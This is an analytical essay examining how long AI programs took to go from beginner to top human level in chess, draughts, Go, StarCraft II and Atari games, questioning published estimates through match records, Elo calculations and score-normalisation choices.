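AI took 10 years to go from beginner to average player and another 16 to reach master level. Those 26 years were 53 per cent of the 49 years it took to reach the top rating, and 65 per cent of the time it took to reach the match win. Dating Belle's master-level play to 1981 would lower these shares to 49 and 60 per cent.

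The part below master is even larger when measured in rating points, covering 1,400 of the 2,102 points between 800 and 2902, or two thirds. By these figures, AI gained about 54 points a year up to master level and about 31 a year after that. The second rate is rough because Belle's rating was American and Rybka's came from the Swedish computer list.

The crossing time depends heavily on which rating represents a typical expert. Grace cites 2200 as professional level, which would make the crossing from beginner 26 years, about half the figure for the best human. But few people make a living from chess at 2200, and using grandmaster level instead gives 31 years.

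Hitech's developers relaunched the chess machine with new software in August 1987. In 48 rated American games from then on, it scored 14.5–6.5 against masters rated below 2400 but 1–7 against players in the national top fifty. A developer who tested it only against those lower-rated masters would have concluded that computers had overtaken expert humans.

These results also depended on how people responded to the machine. According to Berliner's 1988 article, opponents at first threw away winning positions by playing carelessly. Later, about a third of players used their right to refuse a game against a computer, and most of the others came well prepared. As a result, Hitech's rating could lag behind improvements in its play.

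Berliner calculated that computer ratings rose about 45 points a year from MacHack's 1440 to Hitech's 2405, and he forecast a computer world champion by 1998 if the pace held. Ten more years at that pace would have taken Hitech to about 2855, within Hsu's estimate of 2830 to 2860 for Kasparov's rating on the American scale. A computer beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, a year earlier than forecast, but none reached the top rating until 2006, eight years later than forecast.

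Even when chess programs were this strong, experts disagreed about how close they were to championship play. Regan cites a 1990 paper in which Berliner's group concluded that deeper search, without more chess knowledge, would not produce championship play in the foreseeable future. That same year, Hsu's team projected that deeper search would lead to a rating of 3400.

### A match win or a higher rating?

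Using Deep Blue's match win over Kasparov as the end point, instead of the rating, shortens the time AI took to cross the human range by nine years. Grace did not accept the match as the end point because beating Kasparov once does not imply that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall, which she defines as having a higher Elo rating. Deep Blue had no reliable rating, since the 1997 version played only six games under tournament conditions and American ratings are provisional for the first 25 games.

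A short calculation supports Grace's caution. The Elo formula gives a player's expected share of the points as

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400)),

where x is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Suppose two players are exactly equal and draw half their games. Each of them will win a six-game match about 39 per cent of the time, and about 23 per cent of matches will end level. A player 100 points weaker has an expected share of 36 per cent per game and, with a similar proportion of draws, still wins about one match in ten.

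The games also leave room for doubt. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn. Asked whether Deep Blue was now better than the best human, Schaeffer and Plaat answered "No, at least not yet". They thought Kasparov had played better chess but wasted his chances. They also pointed out that because IBM had paid for the match, Deep Blue had skipped the qualifying rounds a human challenger must win and had not proved itself against other top grandmasters. Kasparov asked for a ten-game rematch, but IBM retired the machine.

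On the other hand, chess players decide their champion by a match. If the end point is "beats the world champion", the natural test is winning a match under tournament rules, and the Fredkin Prize set that as its final target years in advance. Deep Blue's result also came from playing a human, whereas Rybka's rating came mainly from games against other programs.

Regan rated each player's moves by comparing them with the choices of the chess program Rybka 3, and his results offer some evidence that Deep Blue played better than Kasparov. For the 1997 match, he rates Deep Blue at 2850 ± 190 and Kasparov at 2585 ± 260. The ranges overlap, and the method may favour machines, since Regan warns that it really measures similarity to Rybka. It also rates Deep Blue about 300 points above Kasparov in their 1996 match, which Kasparov won comfortably.

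The rating test has its own weakness, because the Swedish list must be calibrated to human ratings. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the association lowered its ratings several times to match human ones, including a cut of 100 points in 2000 because the top programs' ratings looked too high. That cut is about twice the 51 points by which Rybka passed Kasparov's peak. At Berliner's pace of 45 points a year, it equals about two years of progress, so a different calibration could easily move the 2006 date. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, which uses the same list, reports that the program Shredder 9 passed human level in 2005.

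The list also covers only programs on home computers, so a faster special-purpose machine could have passed the best human earlier. The article on chess scalings adds Deep Blue to its graph at 2900 but describes that number as somewhat arbitrary.

Later matches help narrow the gap between the two dates. In Regan's list of results, the program Deep Fritz drew 4–4 with Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, in 2002. In 2003 Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior and 2–2 with another version of Fritz. The players and programs scored equally over these 18 games, three times as many as in 1997. In 2005 the machine Hydra beat the leading grandmaster Michael Adams 5.5–0.5, and in 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2.

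By the even-odds test, AI had probably matched the best humans by 2003 at the latest, and possibly in 1997. That puts the time to cross the human range at 40 to 46 years, counted from Bernstein's program. Grace's 2006 is best read as a date by which AI was clearly ahead.

### Eleven or fourteen years beyond the human range

Schaeffer regrets that for many computer scientists the history of computer chess "stops in 1997". Grace's page covers later years but gives two figures for the time from superhuman level to the best performance on record, about 11 years in the summary and at least 14 years further down. Both figures were still there after an update in March 2021.

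Both periods start in 2006. The 11-year period ends in 2017, when AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, had a rating just below 3500. The 14-year period ends in July 2020, when the best program on the Swedish list was rated 3558. The 2020 rating is higher, so 14 years is the figure that fits the page's definition. The 11-year figure in the summary is probably left over from a calculation based on AlphaZero.

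AI's chess rating rose from 2902 to 3558 in 14 years, or about 47 points a year, slightly faster than the average of 43 during its rise from beginner to the top human rating. By this measure, AI progress did not slow after it passed the human range. But the comparison is shaky because, as Regan notes, games between computers do not connect to the human rating system. In 2017, when AlphaZero was rated near 3500, a leading competition for chess programs listed no program above 3230.

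Grace knows of no upper limit to chess performance, but Regan gives a reason to expect one. If a strong program can draw some share d of its games against any opponent, even one that plays perfectly, its expected score is at least d/2, which limits how much higher any opponent's rating can be. If the program can draw half its games against a perfect player, that player's rating is at most about 190 points higher. If it can draw only one game in ten, the limit is about 510 points.

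## Draughts, Go and StarCraft II, and which top player counts as the end

Chess players and chess programs share a rating scale, so the top of the human range in chess can be set as a rating. In draughts, Go and StarCraft II, the date AI reached the top comes from matches against particular people. Choosing a different leading player changes the time AI took to cross the human range by less than two years in Go and by several years in draughts. In StarCraft II, the choice affects whether AI has finished crossing it.

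### Samuel's program and the start of the draughts range

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) reports that AI reached beginner level at draughts, known in the US as checkers, in about 1956 and superhuman level in 1994, so the crossing took about 38 years. AI Impacts describes the data as "somewhat unreliable" and took most of it from Wikipedia, whose accounts disagreed in several places.

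The 1956 date refers to a program by Arthur Samuel of IBM, who demonstrated it on television on 24 February that year. Thomas Watson, IBM's president, arranged a showing for shareholders and predicted that the share price would rise by fifteen points, which it did. AI Impacts takes the rise as a weak sign that the program played at least as well as a beginner. It is very weak evidence, because a computer that could play draughts at all was a novelty in 1956, and investors did not need to judge how well it played.

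Better evidence supports roughly the same date. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* quotes a 1997 book by Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the university's own draughts project. According to the book, Samuel soon had a program that could easily beat novices, and the television demonstration followed. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel rated one version a "better-than-average novice" and reported that a program could learn in 8 to 10 hours to play better than the person who wrote it. AI therefore passed beginner level by 1959, and probably by 1956.

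The program's most famous game was its 1962 win over Robert Nealey, a blind player from Stamford, Connecticut. Nealey did not win the Connecticut title until 1966, and no recognised master had ever won it, but IBM's research newsletter called him a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players. He had apparently built his reputation by beating local players. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* now calls him a "self-described" master.

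Neither side played the game well. Schaeffer's team later analysed it with their program Chinook and found that the position was a draw until Nealey moved the last piece guarding his back row. Samuel's program then made a serious mistake, which Nealey failed to exploit. In a rematch by post the following year, Nealey won one game and drew the other five. Each side had therefore won one of the seven games, so the program was about level with a strong local player.

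Samuel's draughts program was far weaker than the best human players. In 1966 he took it to the world championship match between Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, where it played four games against each of them and lost all eight.

AI Impacts uses the Nealey game to set the latest date by which programs must have passed beginner level. That date is 1962 in its text but 1961 in its table, where the crossing time is given as more than 33 years. Using 1962 would make it more than 32 years.

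The exaggerated reports of Nealey's defeat probably lengthened the crossing. Many researchers came to believe that Samuel had solved draughts, and the University of Alberta says that they moved on to chess and largely ignored the game for over 25 years. When Schaeffer's team applied for funding for draughts research in the early 1990s, the main Canadian science funder turned them down. An official there later asked Schaeffer whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years earlier. A crossing time includes years when nobody is working on the task. Schaeffer's project began in 1989 and produced a program with a claim to the world title five years later.

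### How far Marion Tinsley stood above his rivals

The best human draughts player was Marion Tinsley, an American mathematician who first became world champion in 1955. Counts of his defeats vary. *Chinook* (Propp, 1997) gives nine losses in over a thousand tournament games during a forty-year reign, while *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) gives three between 1950 and 1991. In his 1989 title defence against Paul Davis, Tinsley won nine games, drew 23 and lost none.

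Tinsley's lead looks smaller as a share of the points, because strong draughts players usually draw. He took 64 per cent of the points against Davis. In a 1987 title match against Don Lafferty, whom Propp considers the second-best player, Tinsley won two games and drew 36, for just under 53 per cent of the points. By the Elo formula from chess, those scores correspond to leads of about 100 and 18 rating points.

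These two measures of Tinsley's lead suggest different distances between the last two human levels, Lafferty's and Tinsley's. Tinsley was far ahead of every other player when judged by defeats, so a program might need many years to get from Lafferty's level to his. But the two men were close on points, and by that measure a program at Lafferty's level would have little further to go.

### When Chinook could beat everyone else

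Chinook first looked like the world's second-best player in August 1990, when it came second to Tinsley in the US championship, drew all four of its games with him and won a four-game match against Lafferty. According to the University of Alberta, that result made it the first program in any game to earn the right to challenge for a human world championship.

Later results show that 1990 is too early to say Chinook could beat everyone but Tinsley. Lafferty finished ahead of Chinook in tournament play in 1991 and again in 1993. Schaeffer recalls in *Man Versus Machine* that the program lost matches to Lafferty, Ed Markusic and a Dr Cravens within a few weeks in the summer of 1992. The loss to Cravens exposed a major, long-standing programming error. After the team corrected it, Chinook won its next five matches.

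The team then rebuilt much of the program and gave it a faster computer, an opening library twelve times as large and a far bigger store of solved endgames. The new version beat Oldbury in April 1994 with three wins and nine draws. In July it drew all 18 games of a match with Lafferty, and in August the two drew again, with one win each and 18 draws. Chinook beat Lafferty in January 1995, winning one game and drawing 31.

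A single win in 32 games is a narrow margin. Lafferty still led by eight wins to seven over their 124 games, although most of his wins were against older versions of Chinook. Chinook's results against the whole field are better evidence. It lost 7 of 99 tournament and match games in 1992, but only one of 152 games against masters and grandmasters in 1994 and 1995. The University of Alberta's *Project Milestones* describes it as "miles ahead" of the strongest people at the 1996 US championship. The American Checker Federation rated it 2712 at about that time, 80 points above the best living human, Ron King.

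Chinook could therefore beat everyone except Tinsley by January 1995 if a narrow match win over the second-best player is enough, and by 1996 if the lead has to be clear.

### The match that Tinsley could not finish

It is unclear who counts as the champion, because by 1994 Tinsley no longer held the official title. The American and English draughts federations had refused to let a computer play for the title. Tinsley, who wanted to play Chinook, resigned it in 1991, and it went to Oldbury. The federations then created a separate championship between the best human and the best program. If the end point is the holder of the official human title, Chinook passed that point in April 1994 by beating Oldbury.

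Tinsley won the first man-machine championship, in London in 1992, by four wins to two with 33 draws. One of his wins was a forfeit after Chinook's computer froze in the eighteenth game. The rematch, planned for 30 games, opened in Boston on 15 August 1994. After six draws, Tinsley fell ill with abdominal pains and resigned, and Chinook became champion by default. Doctors found pancreatic cancer, and he died the following April.

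AI Impacts concludes only that Chinook seems to have been "close to as good as the best player" in 1994, although its table labels that year superhuman. The six draws that year are weak evidence even for that cautious claim. Tinsley and Chinook had drawn 33 of their 39 games in 1992 (85 per cent). At that rate, six draws in a row would happen 37 per cent of the time, so they could easily have happened even if Tinsley's lead had not shrunk. Over their five meetings from 1990 to 1994, Tinsley won five games and Chinook two, with 60 draws.

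There are also signs that Chinook had caught up with Tinsley. The two drew all ten of their 1994 games, four at the US championship and six in Boston, and Tinsley narrowly escaped defeat in the second Boston game. Schaeffer felt Chinook was never in serious trouble in Boston. Even so, he and his colleagues say the unfinished match left open who was better.

Using 1994 for Tinsley and 1995 for Lafferty implies that AI overtook the best player before the second-best, which is impossible. This happens because the two dates use different tests. Chinook was counted as overtaking Tinsley after six draws and his resignation, but as overtaking Lafferty only after winning a 32-game match.

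### Draughts without a champion

In 2007, Schaeffer and colleagues settled the comparison with Tinsley in a different way by solving draughts, proving that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They began at the end of the game, where the result is obvious, and worked backwards one piece at a time until they knew the outcome of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. Players must capture when they can, so games reach ten pieces quickly. A second search worked forward from the opening until every line needed for the proof ended in a known result.

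A program that follows this solution never loses from the standard starting position with either side. It therefore scores at least half the points against anybody, so it meets the even-odds test against Tinsley at his best without having to play him. The guarantee does not fully cover tournament play, where players draw lots for the first three moves. The organisers in Boston used 144 such openings, while the proof required solving only 19. The solution also does not show how to beat weaker players as often as possible, so AI Impacts hesitates to call it the end of progress.

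| End point in draughts | Date | Years from 1956 | Years from 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second to Tinsley in the US championship | 1990 | 34 | 28 |
| Official human champion (Oldbury) | 1994 | 38 | 32 |
| Title by default after six draws with Tinsley | 1994 | 38 | 32 |
| Long match win over the second-best player | 1995 | 39 | 33 |
| Clearly ahead of every living player | 1996 | 40 | 34 |
| Cannot lose from the standard start | 2007 | 51 | 45 |

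The end points based on human players all fall within six years of each other, about the same as the uncertainty over the start. Using perfect play as the end point adds another eleven years. Poker's 18-year crossing, from Loki to Cepheus, ends with a program that had in effect solved the game, so the comparable figure for draughts is 51 years, not 38.

### Go: a professional, a champion and the top-ranked player

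In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. AI passed the top human levels much more quickly in Go than in draughts, with a single family of programs, DeepMind's AlphaGo. AlphaGo combined a search through possible continuations with neural networks that suggested promising moves and judged positions.

AlphaGo's first professional opponent was Fan Hui, three times European champion, whom it beat 5–0 in formal games in October 2015. Brundage (2016) points out in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that it won only three of the five informal games, which were played with less time per move. Fan was further from the top of the human range than his title suggests, because the strongest Go players are in East Asia. Brundage places the version that played Fan in the low professional range and its best-known predecessors, Crazy Stone and Zen, in the high amateur range.

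AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, a much stronger opponent, 4–1 in March 2016. An introduction to Brundage's article calls Lee the "reigning world champion", but Go has several international titles and no single champion, and Ke Jie of China was already ranked first. AlphaGo beat Ke 3–0 in May 2017, and Grace uses that year as the end of the human range.

| End point in Go | Date | Least time from beginner | Most time from beginner |
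|---|---|---|---|
| Professional (Fan Hui) | October 2015 | 28 years | 47 years |
| Leading champion (Lee Sedol) | March 2016 | 29 years | 48 years |
| Top-ranked player (Ke Jie) | May 2017 | 30 years | 49 years |

The shortest estimate of how long Go programs took to cross the human range starts in 1987, by which time they had already passed beginners, and the longest starts with the first Go program in 1968. Using the strongest champion as the end point instead of the weakest adds 19 months. The start is uncertain by 19 years, so finding out how well the Go programs of the 1970s played would improve the estimate far more than settling which champion to use.

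The short time between AlphaGo's wins over Fan and Ke does not show that the two players were nearly equal, because DeepMind was improving the program quickly. Brundage puts Lee's rating at around 3500 and the strongest version of AlphaGo from DeepMind's tests at well over 3000. If the program was 400 points behind Lee, it would have won about one game in eleven against him. Within five months, DeepMind improved it enough to win four games out of five.

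Much of AlphaGo's strength came from its hardware. In DeepMind's tests, the ratings of versions with the same basic design ranged from about 2200 on the smallest computer to well over 3000 on the largest, which used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. Brundage notes that this range runs from amateur to professional level, and that humans may therefore occupy a fairly narrow band of possible skill. The version that beat Fan ran on many machines, and the single-machine version was not clearly stronger than him, so the date AlphaGo reached the professional level depends on how much computing power the crossing test allows.

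The choice of top player also changes how accurate old forecasts look. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and predicted that programs would overtake people in four years. Brundage describes this as one year off. The forecast is correct to the year if the end point is Fan, one year early if it is Lee, and two years early if it is Ke.

The 2016 survey of AI researchers used a stricter end point, which none of these matches meets. In AI Impacts' list of survey tasks, a program must beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players have played. The list gives estimates of 50,000 games for Lee over his life and a hundred million for AlphaGo against itself, 2,000 times as many. AlphaGo's win over Ke shows that AI could play better than the best human, but not that it could learn from as little practice.

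### The 11 per cent inference

A 3–0 win does not prove that AlphaGo was stronger than Ke, just as Deep Blue's match win did not prove that it was stronger than Kasparov. If two players were equal, a given one would win 3–0 one time in eight. Grace therefore cites DeepMind's October 2017 announcement that a new version had beaten the May version in 89 games out of 100. She reasons that if the May version could beat Ke in more than 11 per cent of games, the new one would beat him more than half the time.

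The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The new version's odds against the old one are 89/11, or about 8 to 1. Let p be the old version's chance of beating Ke in a game. Under the Elo model, odds multiply along a chain of players:

odds(new beats Ke) = (89/11) × p/(1 − p)

If p is 0.11, the second fraction is 11/89 and the product is 1, so the odds are even. If p is any higher, the new version is the favourite. More generally, a version that beats its predecessor by 89 games to 11 has even odds against anyone the predecessor beats 11 times in 100.

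The three wins in May are much better evidence that the program met this low threshold than that it was outright superior. A program with an 11 per cent chance of winning each game would win three in a row about once in 750 attempts. Because the 89 wins are a sample, the new version's true success rate could plausibly be as low as 81 per cent. That would raise the threshold to 19 per cent, but a program at that level would still win three in a row less than 1 per cent of the time.

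The inference assumes that one number describes each player's strength, so that an improvement against one opponent carries over to all others. The assumption can fail if a new program has learned to exploit weaknesses in the old one that Ke does not share. This concern is reasonable because versions of AlphaGo learned largely by playing against themselves.

In draughts, players with similar ratings can get very different results against the same program. King and Lafferty had almost the same rating and drew their 1996 title match with five wins each. Yet Chinook took 72 per cent of the points in 16 games against King and just under 50 per cent in 124 games against Lafferty. Part of the difference comes from the small number of games against King and from Lafferty having faced older versions of Chinook. Lafferty's cautious style may also have suited him better against a machine.

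Grace's conclusion holds even if the assumption is fairly far off. The 89–11 result corresponds to a lead of about 363 Elo points. Suppose only half of that lead carried over to games against Ke. The new version would then be even with him if the old version beat him 26 per cent of the time. At that rate, the old version would win three games in a row less than 2 per cent of the time. If none of the lead carried over, the match would be the only evidence left.

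The inference makes little difference to the crossing time. AI reached the end of the range in May 2017 if the May version was already better than Ke, or by that October if it took the new version to overtake him.

### StarCraft II: one strong professional

StarCraft is a series of war games in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Players see enemy units only when their own units are nearby. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, estimates that AI took about 21 years to go from beginner level in 1998 to a high professional level in 2018.

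The StarCraft start date is based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs for tournaments. They had the impression that, from 1998 on, a programmer could have written one that beat somebody who had recently learned the game. The game's built-in computer opponent doesn't count, because it could use information hidden from human players. The start date is therefore based on what people later thought was possible, whereas the draughts and Go dates are based at least partly on programs that existed.

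The range ends on 19 December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the Polish professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. Korzekwa notes that MaNa seems to have finished 13th in that year's World Championship Series Circuit. That rank overstates his place in the world, because South Korea, home to many of the best players, had separate standings.

Korzekwa's summary calls AlphaStar's level "high professional", but the table labels the same period "beginner to superhuman". Only the first label fits the evidence. A player equal to MaNa would beat him in all five games about 3 per cent of the time, so AlphaStar's 5–0 win is good evidence that it was stronger than him under the rules of that match, but not that it was stronger than the dozen players who finished above him. The StarCraft range ends at a player who stood well below Lafferty's position in draughts, so AI Impacts' figures for the two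 games cover different ranges of skill.

The start and end dates also come from different games. The 1998 date refers to the original StarCraft and its expansion, Brood War, whereas AlphaStar played StarCraft II, which came out in July 2010. No AI could have reached beginner level at StarCraft II before its release, so the climb from there to MaNa's level took at most about eight and a half years. Using StarCraft II for both dates therefore removes more than half of the published crossing time.

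Counting months makes a smaller difference. Subtracting 1998 from 2018 gives 20 years. The original game went on sale in March 1998, almost 21 years before the match, but counting from Brood War, which came out near the end of that year, gives about 20 again.

AlphaStar's advantages over a person make its level harder to judge. Korzekwa warns that the program compares less well with humans if it is not allowed to give commands faster than they can. It also received data from the game software on all the units it could see anywhere on the map, while MaNa had to move his view from place to place. In January 2019 MaNa won a game against a version that had to move its view as he did.

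### Beating the best players from the screen

The survey's StarCraft II milestone sets a higher end point. In AI Impacts' list, a program must win at least half its games against the top human players while working only from video of the screen. AlphaStar's 2018 match did not meet this milestone because MaNa was not among the very best players and the program did not work from video. Its five wins out of five would have exceeded the required win rate if they had come against top players.

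The question does not specify who "the best" are. A forecaster would count MaNa if they took it to mean the twenty best players on the circuit, but not if they took it to mean the world champion. The video condition is clearer, and it changes the task because a program must first work out what is happening in the game from the picture.

A later version of AlphaStar played under conditions closer to those of a human player. It saw only part of the map in detail at once and had limits on how fast it could act, though it still received data from the game rather than video. In October 2019 DeepMind reported that it placed above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. That is an extremely high level, but in a population of 100,000 players, up to 200 could still be better.

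Respondents to the 2016 survey expected the milestone by about 2022, but the 2023 scoring of their forecasts did not count it as done. As of late 2026, it is unclear whether any system has met it since.

| Start point | End point | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner at the original game (1998) | MaNa (December 2018) | 20 to 21 years |
| Release of StarCraft II (July 2010) | MaNa (December 2018) | About 8 years |
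| Release of StarCraft II (July 2010) | Above 99.8 per cent of ranked players (October 2019) | About 9 years |
| Release of StarCraft II (July 2010) | Best players, from video | Over 12 years, on the 2023 verdict |

The last row relies on public demonstrations, so the survey's looser test of feasibility could give an earlier date. Proving that a program meets the milestone would take a long series of games against the top players of a stated year, because a program that wins half its games would still lose about half its best-of-five matches.

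## Atari games, measured against a professional tester or a world record

Most Atari games have no human opponent to beat, so researchers compare an AI program's score with a human score, but they disagree about whose score to use. They usually use that of a professional games tester who practised each game for about two hours, though the world record is a stricter standard. In 2020, AI passed the tester's score on all 57 games of the standard benchmark. The most world records that a single program has been reported to match or beat on those games appears to be 24, in 2023.

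### The tester

The usual baseline dates from 2015, when DeepMind published the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned 49 Atari 2600 games by trial and error, using only the screen image and the score. DeepMind also had a professional games tester play the same games. *Atari early* (Grace, 2020) quotes the test conditions. The tester practiced each game for about two hours, then played around 20 episodes, each ending when the tester lost or after five minutes. The average score became the baseline. The tester used the same emulator as DQN, with the sound off, and could not pause, save or reload. DQN matched or beat the tester on about half of the games.

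Later papers label the tester's scores differently. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) calls them a "beginner" baseline in one chart, *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) calls them the human average, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) calls them expert scores. Testing games professionally doesn't make someone an expert at any one of them. Someone with two hours' practice at chess or Go would still be a beginner, although a tester probably picks up a new video game faster than most people.

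The tester was also much better at some games than at others, so beating the tester takes much more skill in some games than in others. In Tennis and Double Dunk, the score is the player's total minus the computer opponent's. Fan lists the tester at −8.3 and −16.4, so the tester lost at both. In Breakout, the tester averaged 30.5 points, and later programs have scored 864. In Skiing, however, the tester was nearly perfect. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) gives the tester's score as −4,336.9, compared with −17,098.1 for random play and −3,272 for a perfect run. The tester had therefore covered 92 per cent of the distance from random to perfect play.

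### What 200 per cent means

Raw scores can't be averaged across games, because Pong scores stop at 21 and Chopper Command scores run to almost a million. Researchers convert them to a common scale with a formula that appears in Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*:

normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "agent" is the AI program's average score, "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random, and "human" is the tester's score. Random play gets 0 per cent and the tester gets 100 per cent. A second scale replaces the tester's score with the world record, so that the record is 100 per cent.

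An invented game shows how far apart the two scales can be:

| Player | Points | Tester scale | Record scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| Tester | 1,100 | 100% | 2% |
| Agent | 2,100 | 200% | 4% |
| World record | 50,100 | 5,000% | 100% |

The agent scores 200 per cent on the tester scale, which means it is twice as far above random play as the tester. The record is 5,000 per cent on the same scale, so the agent has covered only 4 per cent (200 / 5,000) of the distance from random play to the record.

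World records in Atari games are far above the professional tester's scores. Toromanoff and colleagues used a website that collects high scores to find records for 58 of the 61 games they studied. On a scale where the tester's score is 100 per cent, the records have a median of about 4,400 per cent and a mean of about 99,300 per cent. Rainbow, a 2017 agent that combined six improvements to DQN, had a median of about 200 per cent and a mean of about 800 per cent on the same scale. On a scale where the record is 100 per cent, Rainbow's median was 4.2 per cent.

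The mean for the world records is more than twenty times the median because the tester scored very little in a few games, and one such game can dominate a mean. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (Fan and Xiao, 2022) reports a mean of about 9,620 per cent of the tester's level for its best agent. About two fifths of that comes from James Bond, in which the tester scored 303 points and the agent about 621,000.

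### Five minutes, thirty minutes or no limit

Longer games allow higher scores, and the tester, agents and record-holders played for different lengths of time. The tester had to stop after five minutes, most agents have had up to 30 minutes, and record-holders have played for several hours. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies, so Toromanoff and colleagues expect its score to be six times as high after 30 minutes as after five. An agent that scored points at the same rate as a tester who survived the full five minutes would then appear to play at about 600 per cent of the tester's level.

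To put agents and record-holders on the same footing, Toromanoff and colleagues removed the time limit. They ended an episode early only if the agent went five minutes without scoring, and otherwise let it run for up to 100 hours. They then tested Rainbow and their own improved version, Rainbow-IQN, under three limits:

| Time limit | Rainbow, median on record scale | Rainbow, records beaten | Rainbow-IQN, median on record scale | Rainbow-IQN, records beaten |
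|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 0 | 2.61% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 1 | 2.81% | 1 |
| None | 2.83% | 3 | 3.13% | 4 |

Rainbow beat three world records when the time limit was removed, up from none. On the typical game, though, the extra time hardly brought its score closer to the record, so the time limit accounts for little of the gap.

The rules of play also affect how many records an agent beats. Rainbow's originally published scores beat two records, but when Toromanoff and colleagues retrained it under stricter rules, it beat only one in 30 minutes of play. Under those rules, the emulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a fixed sequence of moves. The agent also gets no signal when it loses a life, and it has to choose from all 18 joystick actions, including those that do nothing in the game.

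Fan prefers a 30-minute limit, partly because agents in some games, such as Kangaroo, can loop forever. The limit makes the record harder to match, since a person may have built up that score over several hours.

### Agent57 passes the tester on every game

By 2019 the best agents beat the tester on most of the 57 games but failed completely on a few. DeepMind's R2D2 beat the tester on 52 games and its MuZero on 51. MuZero averaged 5,662 per cent on the tester scale but did no better than random play in the game Venture.

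In March 2020 Badia and colleagues, also at DeepMind, reported that their Agent57 scored above the tester on all 57 games. Its average score was 4,766 per cent, lower than MuZero's. Which agent ranks higher therefore depends on whether the end point is a high average or beating the tester on every game.

The last few games were hard for two reasons. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first points, so an agent that tries moves at random learns nothing. In Skiing, the score depends on the finishing time plus a penalty for each missed gate, and it arrives only at the end, so the agent can't easily tell which early mistake lowered its score. Agent57 learns strategies that range from mainly exploring to mainly pursuing points and that differ in how much weight they give to distant rewards. A separate part of the program learns which strategy works best in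 each game.

Agent57 overtook the tester on 51 games within 5 billion frames of play, or about two and a half years at normal speed. Skiing took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years, partly because the tester was so good at it that even a perfect run would score only 108 per cent on the tester scale. The tester had only two hours of practice, so the Skiing result would not count as a pass in a crossing test that allowed both sides the same practice.

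### Did Agent57 meet the survey milestone?

The 2016 survey of AI researchers included the task "Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge". On 1 April 2020 Grace asked four questions to assess whether Agent57 showed that this task had become feasible. The survey defined a task as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year.

Grace thought Agent57 had outperformed professional testers on at least 49 games, the ones in DeepMind's 2015 paper. She was less sure where the human scores for the other eight games came from but guessed that they met a similar standard. She doubted that the testers were especially good. The paper did not describe them as top players, they had only two hours to practise, and she easily found higher scores online for a few of the games, though she noted that the people who set those scores may have had longer to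 play.

Her impression was that Agent57 used no game-specific knowledge, and later evidence supports this. Toromanoff and colleagues regard a signal for each lost life and a shortened list of joystick actions as game-specific help, and according to Fan, Agent57 had neither.

The requirement of "all Atari games" is harder to satisfy, because hundreds of games exist for the Atari 2600 alone. Grace pointed out that the benchmark's creators had picked 50 of the 57 games at random from 123 suitable ones, so success on the sample suggests success on the rest. If Agent57 had been unable to succeed at six of the 123 games, a random sample of 50 would have missed all six only about 4 per cent of the time.

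That argument is weaker if researchers spent eight years adapting their methods to these particular games. Grace thought it unlikely that a different set of games would have delayed a lab by more than a year. The sample also can't represent the 258 listed games that the creators excluded, such as those with no single-player mode.

Finally, she asked whether anything else was wrong with the result. She knew of nothing, but suggested waiting a few weeks. She concluded that the task was more likely than not feasible.

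If so, it arrived early. The median respondent in 2016 gave it a 10 per cent chance by 2021 and an even chance by 2026. These forecasts rest on few answers, 19 for one wording of the question and 20 for the other. Both wordings gave an even chance after ten years, but they disagreed about later dates. One put a 90 per cent chance at 15 years, and the other gave only 60 per cent after 20. (The survey's published figure, 8.8 years, combines the two wordings.)

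One task becoming feasible earlier than forecast is weak evidence that researchers were too cautious. The survey had 32 tasks, and if the forecasts were well calibrated, about three should become feasible before the date by which researchers gave them a 10 per cent chance.

The researcher who scored the survey's forecasts in 2023 did not count the Atari task as done, perhaps because the scoring relied on public demonstrations and Agent57's published results cover only 57 games.

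### Counting broken records

Fan completed the list of world records for all 57 games and proposed counting the games in which an agent's average score at least equals the record. Ties have to count because a record at the maximum possible score, such as 21 in Pong, can't be beaten. By this count, at least 35 records were still unbroken in 2021.

Fan and Xiao reported an agent that broke 22 world records after training on 200 million frames per game, or about 38 days of play. The highest count so far appears to be 24, reported in *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023). That paper's agent, LBC, needed a billion frames, or a little over six months of play. Agent57 trained on up to 100 billion, or 52.7 years. Fan argues that a superhuman agent should also learn about as efficiently as people do, and recommends a limit of 200 million frames, under which the best result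 here is 22 records.

Averages on the record scale can make agents look much better. Fan reports a mean of 126 per cent for Agent57 and 154 per cent for Fan and Xiao's agent, even though most records still stood. Huge wins in a few games outweighed losses in most games.

Capping each game's score at 200 per cent of the record reduces this effect. With this cap, *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an average of 76.67 per cent for LBC and finds that no agent had reached 80 per cent. If LBC also broke 24 records in those results, it scored at least 100 per cent on each of those games, so its average on the other 33 was at most about 60 per cent.

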